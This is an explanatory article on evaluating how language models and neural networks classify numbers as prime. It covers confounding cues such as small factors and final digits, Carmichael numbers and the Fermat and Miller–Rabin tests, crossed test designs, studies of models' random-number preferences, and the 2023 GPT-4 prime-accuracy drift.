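| 39 = 3 × 13 | 24.9% |
| 87 = 3 × 29 | 30.3% |
| 57 = 3 × 19 | 34.6% |
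| 51 = 3 × 17 | 39.5% |

The rate for 91 = 7 × 13 was 29.3%, lower than for three of these multiples of 3. A likely reason is that many players know 33 and 63 from multiplication tables, which rarely include 51 or 57. The players were also in a hurry. Only those who got past the earlier numbers reached the later ones, so the rates don't all describe the same people.

A tester should therefore look at the individual numbers behind each point on the curve. A model that rejects half of the multiples of 7 may be checking for 7 unreliably. Or it may have memorized that half as composites and not be checking for 7 at all, in which case it should reject the same numbers each time the tester asks.

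### Lee and Kim's semiprimes

Lee and Kim also grouped the composites between 1 million and 3 million by number of prime factors and examined which ones their network mislabelled. The network classified about 71% of the semiprimes as prime, but only 1.5% of the numbers with five prime factors. They conclude that semiprimes cause it "considerable difficulty".

A much simpler account predicts the same pattern. The previous section suggested that the network sorts numbers by whether 2, 3 or 5 divides them. A semiprime has only two prime factors, so it is less likely to include one of these than a number with five. The rule "no factor of 2, 3 or 5, so prime" would therefore make most of its errors on semiprimes, even though it doesn't treat them differently from other composites. The right-hand column below gives approximate counts of the rule's errors in this range.

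| Number of prime factors | Share that the network called prime | Share with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.08% | about 61% |
| 3 | 30.17% | 25–26% |
| 4 | 8.36% | about 7% |
| 5 | 1.50% | about 1% |

The rule reproduces the steep fall, but the published rates are all higher than it predicts. For two, three and four factors they are higher by almost the same proportion, a little over a sixth.

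The published figures are also inconsistent. The range contains roughly 390,000 numbers with two prime factors, 493,000 with three, 407,000 with four and 265,000 with five. At the rates in the table, the network would have mislabelled about 25% of all composites, but Lee and Kim put the total at 20 or 21%, and the rule predicts 21%. The breakdown and the total don't seem to describe the same set of answers, so the mismatch between the table and the rule is only weak evidence against the rule.

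A further test, on numbers from 4 million to 6 million, gives a cleaner comparison. The network recognized 78% of the non-primes, and 24% of the numbers it called prime were prime. The rule would give the same figures after rounding. The figures would have been 82% and 28% if the network had also detected multiples of 7, and 71% and 19% if it had missed multiples of 5.

Lee and Kim considered whether their network had learned the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime. When they retrained it without the first 10,000 numbers, where primes are most common, the results were about the same. The results were slightly worse when they trained it only on numbers up to 100,000, which include few examples of the larger primes that appear as smallest factors in the test range. They took these results as strong evidence against a sieve and as a sign of "a deep level of abstraction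 and generalization".

Their results count against a full sieve, but a rule based on 2, 3 and 5 would still work after all of these changes. The network receives each number's remainder on division by 150, so it only has to learn which 110 of the 150 remainders belong to multiples of 2, 3 or 5. Each remainder occurs about 667 times among the first 100,000 numbers, which is plenty. Removing the first 10,000 numbers from the full training range barely changes these counts.

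Lee and Kim also describe 97.94% of the network's false alarms as consistent, apparently meaning that it mislabelled the same numbers repeatedly, as it would if it followed a fixed rule.

The figures fit a network that relies on small factors better than one that has trouble with semiprimes in general. Sorting the errors by smallest factor would have tested this directly. If the network had trouble with semiprimes in general, it should also have mislabelled many even ones. If it relied on small factors, it would have rejected every even semiprime and accepted nearly every semiprime whose smallest factor is 7 or more.

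### Composites that resemble known primes

Language models have made errors with a similar set of possible explanations. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested several models, now superseded, on numbers of the form 2^p − 1. Primes of this form, called Mersenne primes, include 31, 127 and 8,191. The models handled Mersenne primes well at any size, but they often misidentified composites of the same form as prime.

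The smallest composite of the form 2^p − 1 with p prime is 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89. A model might call it prime because it associates this form with famous primes. But these composites also lack small factors. When p is a prime above 2, every prime factor of 2^p − 1 is one more than a multiple of 2p. For p = 11, this rules out every prime below 23. A model that checked only a few small factors would make the same mistake, even if it had no association between this form and primes.

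A composite with no small factors and without the special form can help show whether a model is relying on small-factor checks or on the form. For example, 3,427 = 23 × 149 has the same length, final digit, remainder on division by 3 and smallest factor as 2,047. If a model calls both prime, small-factor checks are enough to explain its answers. If it calls 2,047 prime and 3,427 composite, and does the same for many such pairs, it is probably using the form.

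## Carmichael numbers and other pseudoprimes

A model that used the Fermat test, which calculates a power instead of looking for factors, would make few errors on composites without small factors. The simplest version of the test correctly rejects 347 of the 353 four-digit composites that have no prime factor below 31. A tester who wants to know whether a model relies on the Fermat test therefore needs different composites.

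### The Fermat test

The test is based on a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Testing a number n means choosing a base a, such as 2, and finding the remainder when a^(n−1) is divided by n. If the remainder is 1, n may be prime; otherwise, it is composite.

For 1,147 in base 2, the remainder of 2^1146 is 529, so 1,147 is composite. The calculation proves this without revealing 31 or 37.

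The composite number 341 = 11 × 31 passes the test in base 2. Since 2^10 = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2^10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. And 2^340 = (2^10)^34, so its remainder is also 1. A composite that passes a test which all primes pass is a *pseudoprime* for that test. The number 341 fails the test in base 3, because 3^340 leaves a remainder of 56.

Gordon College's *Primes — Probably* shows that only three composites below 1,000 pass the Fermat test in base 2: 341, 561 and 645. Another 19 have four digits. The rule "passes in base 2, so prime" would therefore score 99.8% on all four-digit numbers, and ordinary test questions would rarely distinguish it from full trial division.

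This rule is a more plausible method for long numbers, and for models that write out their working or run code. For a four-digit number, the Fermat test takes about ten squarings, each followed by a division, which is no easier than trying the primes up to 97. For a twelve-digit number, it takes about 40 squarings, whereas trial division can take more than 78,000 divisions.

The Fermat test also complicates the earlier comparison of 2,047, which is 2^11 − 1, with 3,427. Every number of the form 2^p − 1 with p an odd prime passes the test in base 2, while 3,427 fails, so the test gives the same two answers as a rule that relies on the form. Adding 4,033 = 37 × 109 helps tell them apart, because it passes in base 2 but doesn't have the form.

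### Carmichael numbers

Changing the base exposes 341, but some composites pass for every base that shares no factor with them. These are the Carmichael numbers. Alwin Korselt showed in 1899 how to recognize them from their factors. A composite n is a Carmichael number exactly when:

- n is squarefree, and
- p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p of n.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It is squarefree, and subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560 (2 × 280, 10 × 56 and 16 × 35). The number 341 = 11 × 31 is not a Carmichael number because 31 − 1 = 30 does not divide 340.

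The case of 561 shows why the criterion guarantees a pass. If a base a shares no factor with 561, then by Fermat's theorem a^2 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, a^10 on division by 11, and a^16 on division by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 in all three cases. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide a^560 − 1, and so does their product, 561.

A Carmichael number always has at least three prime factors. Suppose n = p × q with p smaller than q. Then n − 1 = p(q − 1) + (p − 1), so q − 1 could divide n − 1 only if it divided the smaller number p − 1, which is impossible. The semiprimes used as test numbers in the previous section therefore include no Carmichael numbers.

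The Miller–Rabin test, a stronger version of the Fermat test, can show that a Carmichael number is composite. It repeatedly halves the exponent and checks the remainder each time. For 561 in base 2, the exponents 560 and 280 both give a remainder of 1, but 140 gives 67, so 67² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 561. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 560 could have such a square, because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and a prime that divides this product must divide one of the factors.

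*Factoring Carmichael Numbers* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, reaches the same 67 from base 29 and uses it to find factors of 561. Of the numbers on either side of 67, 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 68 shares the factor 17.

No composite passes the Miller–Rabin test for every base. *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) proves that an odd composite above 9 passes for at most a quarter of the bases that share no factor with it.

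### Finding Carmichael numbers without small factors

Carmichael numbers are difficult for the Fermat test but not necessarily for other methods. Checking for divisibility by 3, 5 and 7 rejects all seven below 10,000.

| Carmichael number | Factors | A quick way to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 561 | 3 × 11 × 17 | Digit sum is 12 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | Ends in 5 |
| 1,729 | 7 × 13 × 19 | Divide by 7 |
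| 2,465 | 5 × 17 × 29 | Ends in 5 |
| 2,821 | 7 × 13 × 31 | Divide by 7 |
| 6,601 | 7 × 23 × 41 | Divide by 7 |
| 8,911 | 7 × 19 × 67 | Divide by 7 |

If a model got all seven right, a tester might conclude that it used something better than the Fermat test, when it had only checked for divisibility by three small primes. Small factors also make the Fermat test more likely to identify a Carmichael number as composite, because any base that shares a factor with the number will show that it is composite. For 561, 240 of the 560 possible bases do.

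Slightly larger numbers don't solve the problem. PrimePages' *Carmichael number* lists all sixteen Carmichael numbers below 100,000, and each has a prime factor of 13 or less. Only six below a million have no prime factor below 31.

One way to get more is a formula that Jack Chernick published in 1939, which appears in TalTech's *ITC8240 MillerRabin Exercises*. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. Multiplying out shows why:

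(6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1) − 1 = 36k(36k² + 11k + 1)

The right-hand side is a multiple of 36k, so 6k, 12k and 18k all divide it, as Korselt's criterion requires.

With k = 1, the formula gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. For k from 2 to 5, at least one of the three factors is composite. The next values of k that make all three factors prime are k = 6, which gives 37 × 73 × 109 = 294,409, and k = 35, which gives 211 × 421 × 631 = 56,052,361. The smallest factor is always 6k + 1, so a tester can keep every factor above a chosen size by starting from a large enough k.

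### Comparing them with ordinary composites

A model that calls 294,409 prime may have used the Fermat test, or it may have checked only the primes below 31. To tell these apart, the tester needs an ordinary composite with similar factors, such as 301,069 = 37 × 79 × 103. It has the same number of prime factors, the same smallest factor and the same final digit as 294,409, but it fails the Fermat test in base 2. The third number in the set is the prime 294,439. All three numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

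| Method | 294,409 (Carmichael) | 301,069 (ordinary composite) | 294,439 (prime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final digit and digit sum | prime | prime | prime |
| No prime factor below 31 | prime | prime | prime |
| Fermat test, base 2 | prime | composite | prime |
| Miller–Rabin test, base 2 | composite | composite | prime |
| Full trial division | composite | composite | prime |

Only the Fermat test gives different answers for the Carmichael number and the ordinary composite. Suppose a model answers many such sets and calls 90% of the primes prime. If it also calls about 90% of the Carmichael numbers prime, but few of the ordinary composites, its answers fit the Fermat test.

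If the model labels about 90% of both kinds of composite as prime, a check for small factors is enough to explain its errors, and they are not evidence of a Fermat test. If it labels nearly all of both kinds as composite, it isn't relying on the Fermat test alone. It could be using trial division or Miller–Rabin, or it could have memorized the factors.

Carmichael numbers and primes can also differ in how often they end in each digit. If a Carmichael number n has a prime factor p that ends in 1, then 10 divides p − 1. Since p − 1 divides n − 1, n must end in 1 too. Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026), in *Ours Goes to 211*, analysed the Carmichael numbers up to 10^24. About 14.3 million of them have no prime factor below 150 and are not products of smaller Carmichael numbers. According to the remainders they report, about 93% of these end in 1, compared with about a quarter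 of primes.

A model that tended to call numbers ending in 1 prime would therefore make more errors on these Carmichael numbers than on composites with evenly spread final digits. Chernick's numbers end only in 1 or 9 and always leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 36. The comparison number 301,069 has the same final digit and the same remainder as 294,409.

If the results point to the Fermat test, other pseudoprimes can help identify the base. For example, 4,033 = 37 × 109 passes in base 2 but not in base 3, while 1,891 = 31 × 61 passes in base 3 but not in base 2. A Carmichael number can't distinguish between the two bases unless it shares a factor with one of them.

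Famous numbers need separate analysis. Textbooks use 561 as the standard example of a Carmichael number. The number 1,729 is better known as the Hardy–Ramanujan number, which OEIS's *Carmichael numbers* describes as the smallest that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). A model's training data may include many statements that these numbers are composite. Including them in the average could hide a reliance on the Fermat test that shows up on less familiar numbers.

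### Composites built to pass software tests

Cryptographic software often needs large primes. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) studied the code of widely used cryptographic libraries, worked out which primality test each one applied and, where they could, constructed composites likely to pass it.

Libgcrypt is the closest case to the comparison above. Version 1.8.2 tested a number by dividing it by every prime up to 4,999, then applying the Fermat test in base 2, then running several rounds of Miller–Rabin with pseudorandom bases. A Carmichael number whose three prime factors are all above 4,999 always passes the first two stages. Albrecht and colleagues could also choose factors that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which raises the number's chance of passing each Miller–Rabin round to about 1/4, the highest possible.

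With five rounds, such a number would pass about once in 1,024 attempts. But Libgcrypt's usual checking function ran 64 rounds, which made passing practically impossible. The weakness mattered only in versions before 2007, or for programmers who called an internal function directly.

Other libraries failed more often. JSBN, a JavaScript library, took its Miller–Rabin bases from the primes below 1,000, so Albrecht and colleagues built a composite that passes the test for every one of those primes. JSBN would classify this number as prime no matter how many rounds it ran.

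OpenSSL's documentation gave an error rate below 2^−80, about one in 10^24, but that figure applied to randomly chosen numbers. The default settings had an error rate of 1/16 on some 2,048-bit composites that the researchers constructed. Several libraries changed their tests after the researchers reported the problems.

These results support strong conclusions because the researchers knew the algorithms and could prove in advance that a composite would pass a certain stage. They could have inferred much less from testing the same number on a program they couldn't read.

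In *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020) tested nine smartcards whose code they could not inspect. All but one failed to check properly whether the numbers supplied to them were prime, and even ordinary composites passed. If the researchers had tried only pseudoprimes, they might have concluded that the cards used a weak primality test, when most of them had none.

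### Language models

No published experiment appears to compare language models' prime-or-composite answers on Carmichael numbers with their answers on similar ordinary composites. The closest work concerns what models know about Carmichael numbers. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models wrote proofs for problems from a textbook on randomized algorithms. One problem was about how the Miller–Rabin test handles Carmichael numbers, and the proof by Anthropic's Claude began with a correct statement of Korselt's criterion.

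The blog Computational Complexity reported in November 2025 that none of the AI models its author had tried seemed to know that Miller–Rabin can factor Carmichael numbers. A commenter added that Gemini 3, which Google released soon afterwards, did produce the method, and another suggested that the model might have found it online.

Neither source shows how a model decides whether a particular number is prime. A model that can state Korselt's criterion may still call 294,409 prime after checking only a few small factors, and it would then probably call 301,069 prime too.

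## Separating cues that occur together

Primes differ from other numbers in several easily detected ways at once. Four-digit primes end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and are never multiples of 3 or 7, whereas 38% of four-digit composites are multiples of 3 and 16% are multiples of 7. Over a wider range, primes also tend to be smaller than composites, because primes become less common as numbers get larger.

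Suppose a model calls 90% of primes prime but only 20% of randomly drawn composites. Differences between the two groups other than primality could explain the gap. A *confound* is a difference between two groups, other than the one being studied, that could produce the result by itself.

Drug trials deal with confounds by assigning the drug at random, which balances the other differences between the groups (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). A tester can't randomly assign primality to numbers, so they have to choose prime and non-prime numbers whose other properties balance. Psycholinguists face the same problem when choosing words for experiments, as the title of Cutler's *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* (1981) suggests.

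### Crossing the cues

To cross two cues is to include every combination of them. These four composites cross the final digit with divisibility by 3:

| | 3 does not divide it | 3 divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 1,003 = 17 × 59 | 1,011 = 3 × 337 |
| Ends in another digit | 1,006 = 2 × 503 | 1,014 = 2 × 3 × 13 × 13 |

Comparing only 1,003 with 1,014 changes both cues at once, so a model that used either cue would call 1,003 prime and 1,014 composite. Testing all four numbers shows which cues the model uses. A model that goes by the final digit calls both numbers in the top row prime, one that goes by the digit sum calls both numbers in the left column prime, and one that checks both cues calls only 1,003 prime.

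A real test needs many numbers in each cell. The tester can then compare the rows within each column. If the final digit makes a large difference in the left column and none in the right, its effect depends on the other cue, as it does for a model that checks both.

The next table adds divisibility by 7 and separates primes from composites. It covers all 9,000 four-digit numbers, and a dash marks a combination that no four-digit number can have.

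| 3 divides it | 7 divides it | | Ends in 1 | Ends in 3 | Ends in 7 | Ends in 9 | Another digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Primes | 266 | 268 | 262 | 265 | — |
| No | No | Composites | 248 | 247 | 252 | 249 | 3,086 |
| No | Yes | Primes | — | — | — | — | — |
| No | Yes | Composites | 86 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 514 |
| Yes | No | Primes | — | — | — | — | — |
| Yes | No | Composites | 257 | 257 | 258 | 257 | 1,542 |
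| Yes | Yes | Primes | — | — | — | — | — |
| Yes | Yes | Composites | 43 | 43 | 42 | 43 | 258 |

Composites fill all twenty combinations, so a tester can cross the three cues freely among them. Primes fill only four.

### What an empty cell prevents

Suppose a model calls 95% of the multiples of 3 composite. It may detect divisibility by 3, or it may recognize composites by some other method. Comparing its answers on prime and composite multiples of 3 would separate these explanations, but the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself. The 95% figure therefore can't show that the model distinguishes primes from composites.

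The top two rows do allow that comparison. They contain 1,061 primes and 996 composites, all ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and not divisible by 3 or 7. If the model calls these primes "prime" more often than it does these composites, the three cues in the table can't be the reason. But the result applies only to numbers of this kind. A model might, for example, answer "composite" as soon as it finds that a number is divisible by 3, and handle the rest differently.

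In epidemiology, *positivity* is the requirement that every needed combination can occur. *The Role of Ambient Ozone in Epidemiologic Studies of Heat-Related Mortality* explains that a data set with no cold, high-ozone days can't show how temperature affects deaths when ozone is high.

Bulbulia distinguishes cells that happen to be empty in a sample from cells that can't be filled. Only 42 four-digit numbers end in 7 and are multiples of both 3 and 7, so a random draw of 200 four-digit numbers would contain about one, and a larger draw would solve that problem. But no draw can contain a four-digit prime that is a multiple of 3. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* treats an effect as undefined, rather than unknown, when one side of the comparison is logically impossible.

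### Computing the probability of each answer

Samar Ansari's *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, published in October 2026, shows how much work it takes to separate such cues and where the attempt can fail. Ansari asked language models from 18 open-weight lines, whose weights anyone can download, for a random whole number from 1 to N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

Earlier studies mostly asked the same question many times and counted the replies. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) collected 100 replies for each combination of settings and found that models often gave predictable answers. With that many replies, a number the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing.

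Ansari avoided this by computing the probabilities directly. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model writes 17 as two tokens, "1" and "7". The probability that it answers 17 is a product of three terms:

P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stop after "17")

If a model writes 1 with probability 0.5, then 7 with probability 0.6, then stops with probability 0.9, the answer 17 has a probability of 0.27. The stopping probability is needed because, without it, the answer 1 would be assigned a probability of 0.5, which includes every answer that starts with 1. If the model stops after "1" only 1% of the time, the answer 1 has a probability of 0.005.

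Many models have separate tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, so Ansari computed both probabilities and added them. The total over the numbers from 1 to N is the probability that the model gives a valid answer, and dividing each number's probability by this total gives the distribution of valid answers. For N = 100, this takes at most 200 short runs of the model.

The result has no sampling error, but it depends on what counts as an answer. Ansari omitted unusual spellings and treated a line break as the end of an answer. As a check, 5,000 replies were sampled from one small model, and 58.7% of them gave the model's most likely number, compared with a computed 57.9%.

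Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used a different scoring rule, in which any non-digit character ends the number. They also measured the probabilities after each model's own opening words. For numbers up to 30, Qwen3-8B gave 15 a probability of 0.53 and 17 a probability of 0.47 in their test. In Ansari's test, where the reply began with "Answer: ", the same model gave 17 a probability of 0.957. The small change in how the reply began may matter more than the scoring rule, but we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

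The same method works for judgements, such as whether 1,147 is prime. A tester with access to the model's probabilities could compute how likely it is to answer "prime" and "composite", instead of recording a single reply. This is straightforward only when the model answers directly. Qwen3 models normally write out hidden reasoning first, so Ansari had to switch it off.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

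A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. Ansari compared the two versions in 15 of the model lines. The base models were given two worked examples and then a line ending in "A:", while the tuned models had to continue from "Answer: ", so the number had to come next in both cases. If the tuned models had been free to open their replies in any way, a difference between the versions could have come from either the tuning or the fixed start of the answer. The formats still differed because only the base models were given examples.

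In all 15 pairs, the tuned version was further than the base version from giving every number an equal chance. For numbers up to 30, the tuned gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, while its base version gave it slightly less than an equal share. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) had already found the same direction of change by sampling 1,500 answers from each of several Llama models. Some of those models have 70 billion parameters, while none of Ansari's has more than 8 billion.

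The tuned models almost never chose 1 or N, and they avoided round numbers. Base models also chose the endpoints less often than other numbers, but they did not avoid multiples of 10.

### The preference for odd numbers

These habits make it hard to tell whether a model prefers odd numbers. Multiples of 10 are all even, so a model that avoids them will choose more odd numbers even if oddness plays no part. The model's favourite number is another confound. If a model nearly always answers 17, odd numbers get nearly all the probability, but we learn very little about 19 or 23.

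Ansari therefore removed the multiples of 5, both endpoints and each model's favourite number. For a model whose favourite number from 1 to 30 is 17, this leaves ten odd numbers and twelve even ones. The next table shows the average probability of an odd number divided by the average probability of an even number. The figures before controls are approximate because they were converted to ratios from the shares Ansari published.

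| | Up to 20 | Up to 30 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, before controls | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Base models, after controls | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Tuned models, before controls | 1.17 | 2.55 | 1.46 |
| Tuned models, after controls | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

The controls lowered the tuned models' ratio for numbers up to 30 and raised it in the other two ranges, probably because of the models' favourite numbers. The most common favourite up to 30 was 17, and removing it takes away much of the apparent preference for odd numbers. The most common favourites in the other two ranges were 14 and 42, which are even and had made the preference look weaker.

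After controls, 27 of the 33 results from tuned models favoured odd numbers in the range up to 100. In each of the two smaller ranges, 21 favoured odd numbers and 12 favoured even numbers, a split that chance could easily produce. The 33 results come from only 17 models, because Ansari measured nearly every model with two prompt formats, so they carry less weight than 33 independent results would.

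Removing the favourite number can also leave very little to measure. The tuned gemma-3-4b assigns a total probability of 0.0004 to the 29 numbers other than 17, so its ratio without 17 describes about four answers in 10,000. When Ansari removed each model's top three numbers instead of only the top one, the ratio for numbers up to 100 fell from 2.09 to 1.20.

Telling a model not to pick its favourite number doesn't produce a neutral distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a number up to 100 chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

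### Primes or multiples of 3

Ansari also compared primes with non-primes among the remaining odd numbers. The tuned models gave the average prime 2.10 times the probability of the average non-prime for numbers up to 30, and 1.52 times for numbers up to 100. These ratios could reflect a preference for primes.

After even numbers and multiples of 5 are removed, the only composite numbers left up to 30 are 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. Up to 100, 13 of the 16 remaining composites are multiples of 3. A model that avoids multiples of 3 would therefore produce nearly the same ratios as one that prefers primes, and Ansari reports the contrast as unresolved.

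There is some reason to think that being a multiple of 3 matters. In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) conjectured that people asked for a digit often choose 7 because they want their answer to look spontaneous, and 7 stands out partly because it doesn't belong to the group 3, 6, 9. Models trained on human text could have picked up the same habit, though Ansari had no way to test this.

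The two explanations predict similar ratios. Suppose one model gives multiples of 3 half the probability of other odd numbers and otherwise treats primes and composites alike, while a second gives primes double the probability of composites and ignores divisibility by 3. Among odd numbers up to 30, the average prime gets about 1.9 times the probability of the average composite in the first model and 2 times in the second. Up to 100, the ratios are about 1.6 and 2. Real models differ from each other by far more than these two do.

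A wider range supplies the missing composites:

| | Up to 30 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd composites that don't end in 5 | 3 | 16 | 233 |
| Of these, multiples of 3 | 3 | 13 | 133 |
| Composites that share no factor with 30 | 0 | 3 | 100 |

With numbers up to 1,000, a tester can leave out the multiples of 3 and compare primes with the 100 composites in the last row. The ratio is then 1 for the model that avoids multiples of 3 and still 2 for the model that prefers primes.

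The wider range also separates being composite from being a multiple of 7. Up to 100, the only composites in the last row are 49, 77 and 91, which are all multiples of 7. Up to 1,000, the row has 100 composites, and 63 of them are not multiples of 7.

Computing the probabilities for 1,000 numbers takes about 2,000 short runs, which is practical. The harder problem is that a tuned model may give almost all its probability to a few numbers, leaving tiny probabilities for the numbers that matter.

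### Choosing a number and judging one

Even a clear preference for primes in Ansari's task would not show how models classify numbers as prime or composite, because every number in the range is a correct answer. A model that rarely chooses 21 may still call it prime when asked, and a model that often chooses 21 may correctly call it composite.

A model's preference for certain numbers may differ between tasks that ask for a number. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses random-number requests to estimate which scores a model favours when it grades text. One version of the method puts the grading instructions before the request, in case the bias differs between tasks.

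### Matching, regression and unresolved contrasts

For judgements, matched primes remove the confounds that the tester has thought of. Matching becomes difficult as the list of cues grows, because each extra cue leaves fewer suitable partners. Regression can handle several cues at once. A tester could fit an equation like this to a model's answers:

log-odds of "prime" = a + b × (ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9) + c × (3 divides n) + d × (7 divides n) + e × ln n + f × (n is prime)

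Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The coefficient c estimates how much having 3 as a factor changes the answer when the other terms stay the same, and f does the same for being prime. Size enters as a number, which keeps more information than sorting numbers into "small" and "large".

Regression doesn't supply data for the empty cells. The tester has to assume that a factor of 3 would have the same effect on a prime as on a composite, and no data can test this assumption. A term for "prime and divisible by 3" would be 0 for every four-digit number, so the tester could not estimate its coefficient. Regression would not have made Ansari's prime contrast reliable either, because for numbers up to 100 the estimate would depend mainly on 49, 77 and 91.

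When cues overlap, part of the result is also open to more than one explanation. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 are. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances: the difference in value on a logarithmic scale, and the number of digits to change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other. Together, the distances explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings. Value alone explained 61% and digits alone 21%, which add up to 82%. The extra nine or ten points are variation that either distance could explain, because numbers with similar digits tend to have similar values.

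Marjieh and colleagues also built questions where the two distances give different answers. In one, the model has to choose whether 231 or 357 is closer to 331. The number 231 differs in only one digit, but 357 is much closer in value. Choosing 231 would suggest that the model relied on the digits, which is evidence the regression alone can't provide.

Setting cues against each other can introduce a new confound. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines questions like whether 2 km is longer than 1,900 m, where the larger unit favours 2 km and the larger number favours 1,900 m. Models were accurate when the two cues agreed, and their errors clustered where the cues cancelled out. But the cues cancel out when the two quantities are nearly equal, so a model that converted the units and made small mistakes would also do worst there.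 Comparing 2 km with 150 m would help separate these two explanations, because the cues still conflict but the lengths are far apart.

Testers can't remove every confound, so they should report the ones that remain. Ansari published the prime ratios and the numbers behind them but drew no conclusion about primes. For numbers up to 30, the prime ratio was 2.10 and the controlled odd-number ratio was 1.24, so the prime ratio would have looked like the stronger finding if Ansari had not listed the three remaining non-primes.

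## Telling a cue from a habit of answering yes or no

GPT-4 appeared to lose its ability to recognize primes between March and June 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked both versions whether the same 500 numbers were prime. The March version called 97.6% of them prime, and the June version called 2.4% prime. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, changed in the opposite direction, from 7.4% to 86.8%.

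All 500 numbers, from a data set by Zhang and colleagues, were prime. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%, so the scores couldn't show whether GPT-4 had become worse at recognizing primes or had only changed its usual answer. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (2023) reports that Zou thought it was probably an oversimplification to say ChatGPT was getting dumber, a question some headlines had raised.

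The form of the replies had changed too. The prompt told the models to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". The June version of GPT-4 skipped the steps and gave only the answer. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and reason afterwards. When asked whether 17,077 is prime, it answered "[No]", then tried some divisors and correctly concluded that the number is prime. Chen and colleagues counted this as a wrong answer, so GPT-3.5's low score in March partly reflects the order in which it wrote its reply.

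### The semiprime follow-up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, tested the same four versions on composite numbers, which the original test had left out. They used 500 semiprimes between 1,000 and 20,000 with no prime factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 again changed in the opposite direction. This suggests that the apparent collapse in GPT-4's accuracy was largely a change in its default answer.

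Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. A capability is something the model can do, whether or not a particular prompt brings it out. Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the first stage of training. Fine-tuning, which companies repeat regularly, mostly changes how the model behaves, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. AI Snake Oil concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the results did not show a loss of capability.

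Kapoor told Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March, which would have changed its default answer from "yes" to "no". This was speculation, since outsiders couldn't see the training data. The follow-up also doesn't show that the capability stayed the same, because we can learn very little about what a model can do when it gives nearly the same answer to every question.

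### The revised test

In August 2023, Chen and colleagues published an expanded test with 1,000 numbers. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn uniformly at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

They also published how often each version gave each answer to each kind of number, and we can use those figures to calculate the rates below. The last two rows show the expected scores of two shortcut rules on numbers chosen in the same way.

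| | Primes called prime | Random composites called prime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 29.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 0.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 30.2% | 76.2% |
| Prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 100% | 32.6% | 83.7% |
| The same, and 3 does not divide it | 100% | 17.6% | 91.2% |

The 14.8% rate for GPT-3.5 in March is twice the 7.4% that Chen and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper. Both versions give the figure 7.4%, but the first gives it as a share of 500 questions and the second as a share of 1,000, so one of them may be a mistake. The other three rates for primes match the first version.

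GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March, almost exactly what the final-digit rule would get, so this result is no evidence that the model could do more than check the last digit.

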